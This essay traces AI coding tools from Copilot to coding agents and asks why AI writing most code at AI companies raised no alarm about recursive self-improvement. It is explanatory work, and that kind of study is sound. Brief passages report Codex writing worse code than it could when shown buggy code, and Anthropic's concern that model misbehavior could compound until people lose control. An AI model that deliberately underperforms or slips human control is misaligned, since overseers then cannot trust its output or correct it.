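# How AI Came to Write Code in Small Steps, and Why No Single Step Raised an Alarm

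## The self-improvement threshold and what would count as an alarm

Until early 2025, people wrote nearly all the software that AI companies use to build their models. At that time, AI wrote a few percent of the code at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, as the company disclosed the next month in *When AI builds itself*. Many people who worried about advanced AI had expected that point to be a moment for alarm, because an AI that writes the code behind AI helps make its own successor. Yet people did not widely treat any release from those fifteen months as the point when AI crossed that threshold, and they still do not.

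The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. In its full form, the process runs without human direction. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, then doubts that anything like this is under way.

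A better coding model can help build its own replacement, because engineers may use it right away on the software that trains the next model. Most products, such as cars, don't help make their successors. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The build times would be 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and in this simplest version of the explosion they would never add up to more than 24 months, however many generations there were. Real training runs also need chips and electricity, which better code can't supply on its own, and if the speedup shrinks with each generation, the pace levels off. Good's conclusion therefore depends on the gains continuing, which nobody can establish by reasoning alone.

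Anthropic said the rare misbehavior in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. A faster development cycle also leaves people less time to catch problems.

### Three different thresholds

A self-improvement threshold is the point at which AI's part in building its successors is large enough to call for a response. People have at least three different points in mind when they talk this way:

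- the code threshold, where AI writes most of the code at a company that builds AI;
- the speed-up threshold, where AI measurably speeds up AI research;
- the successor threshold, where AI builds its successor without people.

Anthropic had passed the code threshold by May 2026. Its figure is the share of lines merged into the company's codebase that AI wrote. It doesn't measure who decided what to build, and Anthropic's engineers were still directing and reviewing the work.

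A large rise in code can bring a smaller rise in research, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose coding fills half of a researcher's week, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The same work now takes 1/2 + 1/16 of a week, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reported running into it when engineers began producing much more code and human review became a bottleneck.

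People disagree about how much faster research went. Thomas Kwa works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In a July note, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in code per contributor and assumed that each line was as good as before. Every economic model Kwa tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. That is higher than the toy sum would suggest, since the toy sum fixes coding at half the week. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accepted Kwa's assumptions.

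It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has passed the speed-up threshold, but it probably has too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also covers every cause of faster progress, and METR only tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, all of these estimates are above 1, and the speed-up threshold requires only that.

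As of December 2026, no company is known to have reached the successor threshold. Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet." The missing part is mostly judgment. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard pointed out that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the situation as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy."

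Some of those human jobs have since shrunk. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. An AI that builds its successor without people would have to make those choices too.

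Other thresholds matter besides the successor threshold. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial research speed-up before full automation.

News coverage tended to conflate the thresholds. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) opened by describing AI that would soon advance itself without human involvement, but Anthropic had written that this was "not inevitable". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the spread of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" on social media to a report about programmers' output. Someone who hears that phrase and looks for a machine that rebuilds itself will find none, and may reasonably conclude that nothing has happened.

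### What an alarm does

The standard account of an alarm in this debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term recursive self-improvement. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in the 1960s. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room while smoke poured in. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who feigned apathy.

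Yudkowsky thinks people in the room don't want to look panicky, so each tries to look calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm creates common knowledge that there is a reason to leave. Everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Grace (2021) restates this as common knowledge that "freaking out" is socially acceptable. The alarm has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false.

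Yudkowsky predicted that no such alarm would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There would be signs, but people could always dispute what they meant. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned something about computers, but also that chess was easier to mechanize than they had thought. People can argue similarly that if AI writes 80% of code, perhaps typing it was never the hard part.

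The essay was about AGI, but the idea also applies to self-improvement. An alarm moment is a single event after which most informed people agree, and know that others agree, that a response is due. A measurable threshold could be an event after which 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than a fixed benchmark, such as how Brian Christian, who wrote a 2020 book on aligning AI with human values, sounded in 2021. This measure leaves out everyone who isn't a researcher, and researchers can be worried without agreeing that a response is due. But it does capture how people sound in public, which is what Yudkowsky cared about.

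One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that smoke is public too, and that people obey fire alarms partly because they did drills as children. If that's right, even a somewhat arbitrary threshold might work as an alarm, provided people had practiced responding to it.

AI companies have set themselves thresholds of roughly this sort. OpenAI rates its models for their ability to improve AI, and in November 2026 it put GPT-6.2 Astra at the level it calls High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold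 doesn't work well as an alarm if, almost four months later, reviewers can say only that the models plausibly crossed it.

A public announcement that a threshold has been crossed doesn't settle the matter either. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, called the framing unusually consequential, then told business readers that the model's ability to operate their software for them might matter more immediately.

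### The tools and how people measure them

Programmers handed over the work through three kinds of tool. Code completion suggests the next words or lines as a person types, and the person accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. A chat assistant answers requests in conversation, and the person copies its code into an editor, runs it and pastes any error message back into the chat. A coding agent does these steps itself in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs the code, reads the errors and tries again. The boundaries are blurry because one product can offer all three.

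Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer shows which of the good models are better.

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Anthropic cites a horizon of about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. That is an eightfold rise, or one doubling every four months. No point on the scale marks a threshold, because a model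 that manages twelve-hour tasks is not different in kind from one that manages eleven-hour tasks.

### The small-steps explanation

According to the small-steps explanation, nobody raised an alarm because no single step was large enough to prompt one. Each new model or tool did a little more than the one before, so a person who had not reacted last month had no new reason to react this month.

The idea that small steps dulled the reaction is somewhat plausible at first glance. Spread evenly over fifteen months, the rise in Anthropic's share of merged code comes to about five percentage points a month, which probably wouldn't alarm anyone. The idea would have better support if people at the time described each release as a modest gain on the last. The support would be stronger still if people who saw the whole change at once, such as programmers returning after a year away, were much more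 alarmed than those who had followed every release.

Several findings would count against it. Programmers might have recognized some release as a big jump when it came out, and still raised no alarm. People might have seen the entire rise on one chart and carried on as before. Or the important numbers might have stayed inside the companies, in which case outsiders missed the steps because they never saw them, not because the steps were small.

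The smoke experiment also poses a problem for the small-steps explanation. The smoke built up gradually for everybody, yet most of the students who sat alone responded. The result depended on who else was in the room. One experiment with smoke can't settle a question about software, but it shows that the same gradual change can produce very different reactions. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the steps being small, since people can argue about a large step too. Silence after a series of small steps therefore fits both explanations. Silence after a large step would favor Yudkowsky's, while alarm would favor the small-steps explanation.

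[Correction: in the paragraph on Kwa, the last sentence should read "That is higher than the sum above, which fixes coding at half the week, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion."]

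## 2021 to 2023: code completion and chat assistants

Programmers had autocomplete long before 2021, but it mostly finished a name they had already started to type. On June 29, 2021, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers keep their code, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines and functions. GitHub (2021) called it an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two people working on code together.

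### How code completion works

Copilot ran on a version of Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code. A language model takes some text and predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The software adds that token to the text, runs the model again, and repeats until it has a line or more to suggest. The starting text is the file the person is editing. As VentureBeat explained, its function names and comments serve as cues.

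Suppose someone is writing a Python script for a club's membership list and types these two lines:

```python
def average_age(members):
    # ignore members with no age on file
```

A moment later, grey text appears below the cursor:

```python
    ages = [m["age"] for m in members if m["age"] is not None]
    return sum(ages) / len(ages)
```

The first suggested line collects the ages that exist, and the second divides their total by how many there are. The model needs no information about the club to suggest these lines. The word `ages` is a likely first word after a function name like `average_age`, and programmers nearly always average a list of ages by dividing its sum by its length. The person presses Tab to accept the suggestion.

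If nobody in the club has an age on file, the list is empty and this code tries to divide by zero. Copilot predicted the code without running it, so the bug stays hidden unless the person spots it or runs the script with no ages on file.

At first the model used only the text before the cursor. GitHub (2023) announced in February that Copilot would also use the text after it, a method called "fill in the middle". For example, if a later line rounds the result of `average_age`, the function should probably return a number. The grey "ghost text" came out of trial and error. A GitHub executive told Mearian, a journalist at Computerworld, that the team had first expected to build a tool for documenting code.

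### Codex and the HumanEval test

About a week after the launch, OpenAI published its tests of Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Researchers had often graded AI-written code by how closely it resembled a reference solution, which works poorly because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues instead ran the code and counted a problem as solved only if the code passed all its tests. Their problem set, HumanEval, had 164 small problems with function names, descriptions and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on GitHub, which already held answers to many published problems.

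The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from the year before, solved none. The largest free model from Tabnine, a leading autocomplete product, solved 2.6%. This was a big jump from a very low base, but Chen and colleagues still expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course to do better than Codex.

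With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works, the researchers generated *n* = 200 answers to each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged this over the problems:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random are all wrong.

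Ten tries per problem solved 47% of the problems. If every problem had been equally hard, with a 28.8% chance of success on each try, ten tries would have solved about 97%, so some problems must have been far harder for Codex than others. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, Codex wrote correct code to add one to every number in a list on 90% of tries, to sum the odd numbers in even positions on 17%, and to undo a scrambling that rotates letters in groups of three on 0.5%. A hundred independent tries at the last problem would include a correct answer about 39% of the time.

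But a hundred attempts are only useful if there is a way to find a good one. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. Choosing, from a hundred attempts, the one to which the model assigned the highest probability raised this to 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. A completion tool can't normally use tests to choose, because there are none yet for a line somebody is still writing. Later coding agents could run the code and try again.

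Codex also got worse quickly as instructions got longer. When the researchers chained together simple steps, such as making text lowercase and then removing every third character, each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of two, adding five steps would leave 1/32 of the original rate, whereas a person who can chain two such steps can usually chain seven.

OpenAI's next models improved on this more gradually. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists one-attempt scores of 33.5%, 39% and 47% for later Codex models.

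### How much code Copilot wrote

GitHub published several figures for the share of code that came from Copilot, and they are easy to mix up. In *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021), Axios first reported one as a share of all new code, then corrected the story and headline because the figure applied only to some languages. GitHub (2022) gave another when it put Copilot on general sale at $10 a month, after more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview.

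| Date | Share from Copilot | What GitHub counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | about 30% | newly written code in some languages |
| June 2022 | nearly 40% | files with Copilot switched on, in popular languages such as Python |
| June 2022 | 27% | users' code, average across languages |
| February 2023 | 46% | users' code, average across languages |
| February 2023 | 61% | users' code in Java |

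Only the 27% and 46% figures are directly comparable. The share rose by 19 percentage points between them in about eight months, or a little over two points a month.

These shares also cover only people who had chosen to use Copilot. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reported that users accepted only 26% of its suggestions. Copilot could still have written a large share of their code, because it makes many suggestions and a rejected one adds nothing to the file.

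GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told investors that Copilot wrote up to 35% to 40% of the code in files where it was enabled, and CIO Dive quoted him calling this "a mind-blowing productivity improvement". But the share of code is a poor guide to productivity, because the lines Copilot gets right are often lines a programmer could have typed without thinking, and checking its suggestions takes time.

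### The first controlled trial

To measure how much time Copilot saved, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran an experiment in May and June 2022, just before its general release (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Both groups could search the web as usual.

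The task was to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server is a program that sends web pages to browsers that request them. This one only had to read a request as text and return the right text, without using a real network. Timing ended when the code passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes.

In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, or about 2.3 times the speed. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Copilot users were slightly more likely to finish, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants underestimated the effect, guessing on average that Copilot raised productivity by 35%.

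The trial is decent evidence that completion helped with this kind of task in 2022, but much weaker evidence about ordinary programming. A toy server is a short, standard program written almost from scratch, which suits a model trained on code for many servers. Peng and colleagues noted that they had not studied large shared projects or code quality. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

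Amdahl's law applies here too. Axios noted in 2021 that most programmers spent less than half their time writing code, so even this speedup would make a whole week's work at most about 1.4 times faster.

Other early results were also positive. *Dear Diary* (2024) cites a study at ANZ Bank that found an average productivity gain of 42% from Copilot, but adds that the gains are not always straightforward. The 55.8% figure has remained in use despite such caveats. GitHub advertised Copilot as making people "up to 55% faster", and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) still cites the trial among its evidence that such tools help.

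### What people said about Copilot

Some early users saw Copilot as more than a small step. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that hundreds of developers inside the company used it daily and that their most common reaction was "the head exploding emoji" (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). A year later, the programmer Mark Jaquith wrote in *GitHub Copilot* (2022) that it had "utterly changed" how he wrote code and that he could never go back.

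So some programmers noticed a jump and raised no alarm about self-improvement. This is only weak evidence against the small-steps explanation, because a tool that failed most beginner problems on its first try gave people little reason for alarm, however surprising it was.

Most of the discussion was about productivity. Axios described Copilot as a "more sophisticated autocomplete tool". GitHub compared its importance to that of compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. GitHub's *Research* (2022) said that Copilot "isn't designed to build software by itself" and that assembling the parts was up to developers. These descriptions were accurate at the time, and they presented Copilot as a kind of tool programmers were used to.

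Copyright was the main complaint. Much public code has a license requiring anyone who reuses it to credit the author or share their own code, and a model might reproduce it without doing either. Chen and colleagues argued that training on public code had been considered fair use, and reported that fewer than 0.1% of outputs in one study appeared to match the training data. The dispute and worries about education and security take up much of the reception section in Wikipedia's *GitHub Copilot*. On security, Axios reported that academics at New York University found flaws in 40% of the code Copilot produced in their tests.

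Journalists raised the question of jobs, mostly to reassure people. Metz (2021) described Codex in the New York Times article *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code*, whose headline called this "Good News for Humans". The article opens with a programmer, Tom Smith, giving Codex a job interview, and Metz reported that it passed several of the coding questions instantly. In early 2022, some Hacker News commenters feared for their careers because of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. James Shore disagreed in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, arguing that the core of the job is working out what people want and expressing it clearly.

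Hardly any of the discussion of these tools' risks was about AI building AI. Chen and colleagues included a long section on the hazards of Codex, covering over-reliance, bias, jobs, security, energy use and the law. They also discussed misalignment, in which a model fails to do what the user wants even though it could. When they gave Codex code with subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it was capable of, and this gap grew with model size. They warned that such problems would probably get worse as models improved, but they did not discuss Codex helping to build its successors. The omission wasn't because nobody on the team cared about the dangers of advanced AI, since the paper's co-authors included Dario Amodei, who had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic.

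### The people who did talk about self-improvement

A few people on AI risk forums did connect coding assistants to recursive self-improvement. In spring 2022, Michaël Trazzi argued in *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* that the debate had focused too much on an AI that improves itself without human help. Trazzi expected people to stay involved for some time, with each coding model helping them build the next one a little faster. This is the partial form of recursive self-improvement, which Trazzi thought could eventually lead to the full one.

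The argument starts with a hypothetical case in which Copilot completes 1% of lines perfectly, so its developers work about 1% faster. They finish the next version slightly sooner, that version completes 2% of lines, and so on. Trazzi admitted that the Copilot of the day was "still pretty rudimentary" and of little use for advanced machine learning. Trazzi also warned that a company might keep its best coding model private and pull ahead, in which case outsiders could miss even large steps.

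One commenter objected that the sum works only if each new version costs less than 1% more to develop than the last, and that software improvements usually get more expensive as the easy ones run out. Trazzi replied that better tools would attract more users, data and research. Another commenter asked why the argument didn't apply to compilers, which have helped people write better compilers for decades without an explosion. Trazzi answered that compilers don't learn from data, and that nobody can improve them just by adding computing power.

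The commenters also disagreed about whether there is a critical point at which an intelligence explosion begins. One thought that if a weak AI could already help people make better AI, that was evidence against such a point. Another replied that the point might lie further ahead. Copilot could not settle the question, because both sides expected modest help of this kind to come first.

*Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) collects cases such as AI systems designing circuits for the chips that run AI, and AI feedback replacing human feedback in training. People usually still had to put these improvements to use. A small group of people was watching for self-improvement from early on, but the examples they could point to were still minor.

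### What chat changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general chatbot, but programming was prominent from the start. In the first sample on the launch page (OpenAI, 2022), a user pastes in broken code and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT first asks what the code is supposed to do and whether the snippet is complete. A completion tool can't ask such questions because it can only continue the text in front of it.

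The person with the membership list could now describe the whole task in a sentence: write a Python function that takes a list of club members and returns their average age, ignoring anyone with no age on file. The reply might contain the same two lines as before, wrapped in a complete function and followed by an explanation. The person copies the function into the script and runs it. If nobody on the list has given an age, Python stops with a `ZeroDivisionError`. The person pastes that message into the chat and gets back a corrected version:

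```python
def average_age(members):
    ages = [m["age"] for m in members if m["age"] is not None]
    if not ages:
        return None
    return sum(ages) / len(ages)
```

The person copies the corrected function over the old version and runs it again, and now it works. The model has written the whole function, including the fix, but the person had to run it, notice that it failed, paste the error message into the chat and decide that returning nothing was acceptable. For a ten-line script this takes a minute or two. In a large codebase, where a bug may depend on a dozen files that the model hasn't seen, finding the right code to paste can be most of the work.

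Chat helped beginners in a way that completion did not, because they could ask for a program without knowing how to start one. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was much better at writing programs on request. In a November 2023 New Yorker essay that Slashdot excerpted, the programmer James Somers described getting GPT-4 to add a feature to a game of Snake that showed players how far they had strayed from the most efficient route. GPT-4 took about ten seconds, and Somers was not sure he could have done it unaided. He still considered himself the better programmer, "for the moment".

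GitHub moved Copilot to GPT-4 during 2023 as well, and The Decoder quoted the company as reporting "significant gains in reasoning and code generation".

Chat assistants made discussion of programming jobs gloomier. In *It's the End of Computer Programming as We Know It* (2023), New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo repeated a prediction by Matt Welsh, a former Google engineer running an AI start-up, that "Programming will be obsolete". Manjoo acknowledged that Welsh might be self-serving but found the prediction plausible, while noting that the tools still worked mainly as assistants.

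The effect was small inside at least one AI company. Anthropic describes its staff in these years asking early chatbots for short snippets and copying them into text editors. The number of lines each of its engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 through 2024. This suggests that completion and chat did not bring AI research anywhere near the speed-up threshold, even as GitHub reported that Copilot generated almost half of its users' code. The tools may still have saved time that engineers spent on other things.

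### The March 2023 call for a pause

People did raise an alarm in this period, but it was about increasingly powerful AI systems in general rather than AI writing code. On March 22, 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures a week later, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since reached 31,810.

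The signatories were reacting to a general model that anyone could talk to. They wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and they worried about propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people, and the loss of control of civilization. They never mentioned AI writing code or helping to build better AI. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not cover products already on the market, so programmers could have kept using Copilot throughout.

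Some people who thought about the risks of self-improvement surely signed the letter too, and the subject came up elsewhere. *AIs accelerating AI research*, a forum post from April 2023, argued that language models could speed up research more than earlier tools had, and that the gains could grow with each jump in scale. The post reached far fewer people than the letter.

The letter fits the small-steps explanation fairly well. GPT-4 struck many people as a large step, and some of them responded within days. Copilot had also impressed its first users, but it prompted no similar response. One likely reason is that Copilot did one narrow job, and only for programmers, while anyone could try a chatbot and be unsettled by how much it could do.

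The letter also fell short of a full alarm. Informed people disagreed publicly about whether a pause was needed, and the leading labs went on to train more powerful models.

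## 2024 to October 2025: agents that run and correct their own code

People using chat assistants had to run the code and paste any errors back into the chat. In 2024 and 2025, companies and university researchers built coding agents that could run the code and read the errors themselves.

### How an agent fixes a bug

A language model only writes text, so an agent pairs it with an ordinary program that runs the commands it writes. The program gives the model a task and a list of available commands, such as ones for searching files or running tests. When the model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next one. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a spending limit.

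Suppose the club from the earlier example now has a website, and someone reports that the statistics page crashes for a new junior section where nobody has an age on file. The site still uses the first version of `average_age`, which divides by zero in that case. An agent that has only the bug report might work like this:

1. It searches the files for "average age" and finds the function in `stats.py` and the page that displays the result in `page.py`.
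2. It reads both files and writes a short plan: reproduce the crash, then fix it.
3. It writes a test that builds the page for a club with no ages, and runs it. The test fails with a `ZeroDivisionError`.
4. It edits `average_age` to return `None` when there are no ages, and runs the test again.
5. The test fails with a new error, `TypeError: type NoneType doesn't define __round__ method`. The page rounds the average to a whole number, and Python can't round `None`.
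6. It edits the page as well:

```python
def age_line(members):
    average = average_age(members)
    if average is None:
        return "Average age: not known"
    return f"Average age: {round(average)}"
```

7. It runs all the project's tests. They pass, so it stops and summarizes what it changed.

With a chat assistant, the person would probably have thought the bug was fixed after step 4. They would have found the second error by loading the page, then pasted it into the chat along with `page.py`, which the model did not yet have. The agent now runs the code and gives the model the errors and files, so the person only reports the bug and approves the change. They have less reason to look closely. The agent decided that the page should read "not known", and the person will learn this only by reading the summary or the code.

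*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early agent of this kind from Princeton University, had the model write a "thought" and then a command at every step. In one example from the paper, the agent views a 3,093-line file that sorts equations into types. It writes that the code should check whether all the powers in an equation are the same, then replaces lines 404 to 407.

The commands themselves made a large difference. SWE-agent shows the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time, because irrelevant text costs money and makes the model perform worse. If an edit would break the file's syntax, SWE-agent discards it and prompts the model for another. The researchers compared several setups on 300 real bugs, all using GPT-4 Turbo. The model fixed 2.7% of the bugs when it had to write the whole fix in a single attempt. A loop with an ordinary command line raised this to 11%,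 and a loop with SWE-agent's commands raised it to 18%.

Changes to the software around the model raised the success rate almost sevenfold without anyone training a better model, although each successful fix cost about $1.67 instead of 13 cents. Anyone who watched for self-improvement by following model releases would have missed this gain.

### SWE-bench from 2% to saturation

Those 300 bugs came from *SWE-bench*, which became the main benchmark for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

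On SWE-bench, a model's fix counts only if it passes the tests that the human fix passed, including a median of 51 tests that check whether older features still work. The benchmark is much harder than HumanEval, where each problem needed a few lines. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed about 33 of them.

The best model in the first round, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose some files in advance, and the model read them and wrote a fix in one attempt, with no chance to run the code and correct it. In one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the cases. But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that people had edited, it still solved only 4.8%, so finding the right files was only part of the problem.

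In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it marketed as an AI software engineer. Cognition reported that Devin had solved nearly 14% of a random quarter of SWE-bench. About two months later, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the whole benchmark, and the Princeton team released its code for anyone to use.

Some of the tasks were unfair. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that some tests were too specific, some bug reports were too vague, and some projects were hard to set up. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original and 33% on the new version, so scores on the two are not comparable.

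| Date | System | Score | Version of SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, without a loop | 2% | original |
| March 2024 | Devin | 14% | a quarter of the original |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | original |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | Verified |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% | Verified |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | Verified |

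By June 2026, Anthropic described the benchmark as saturated. Scores rose very fast, but no row in the table is an obvious place to raise an alarm. The largest gap, between 12% and 49%, is partly due to the change of benchmark.

The agents became everyday products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February, and OpenAI followed in May with a coding agent called Codex, reusing the name of its 2021 model. Programmers could give either one a task in their own codebase. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged began to climb that year. The company says the increase began when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy.

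A model's high SWE-bench score doesn't guarantee that a programmer using the model gets more done. Every SWE-bench task comes with a written bug report and tests that determine whether the fix works, and much real work has neither.

### The trial that found a slowdown

Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected programmers' productivity on real work. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. One of the programmers, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

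Each programmer listed real tasks their project needed and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they finished 246 tasks that took two hours on average.

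Listing the tasks beforehand was important. Earlier field studies had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces. Becker and colleagues measured the change in time on tasks that the programmers had already defined:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

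Before the tasks, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers thought it had taken about 80.

Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

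The slowdown is less certain than the error in the developers' estimates. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been tiny. It also applies to a narrow group of developers, who knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to help in this one.

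Participants in the 2022 Copilot trial had made the opposite mistake, underestimating how much the tool helped. People evidently judged their own speed poorly, whether or not AI was helping.

### What happened when METR measured again

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

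When METR (2026) published these numbers in February, it also explained why it didn't trust them. Many programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

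The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thought the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Task times were also hard to measure because some people worked on something else while an agent ran.

Programmers' refusals to work without AI may be the most informative result. In early 2025, METR could find experienced programmers willing to give up AI for half their tasks, but by the end of the year it was struggling to. Part of the reason was that METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, but it attributed most of the reluctance to programmers expecting more from the tools.

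METR has since tried methods that require fewer resources. In one exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI. The sessions were from January 2026 and came from seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

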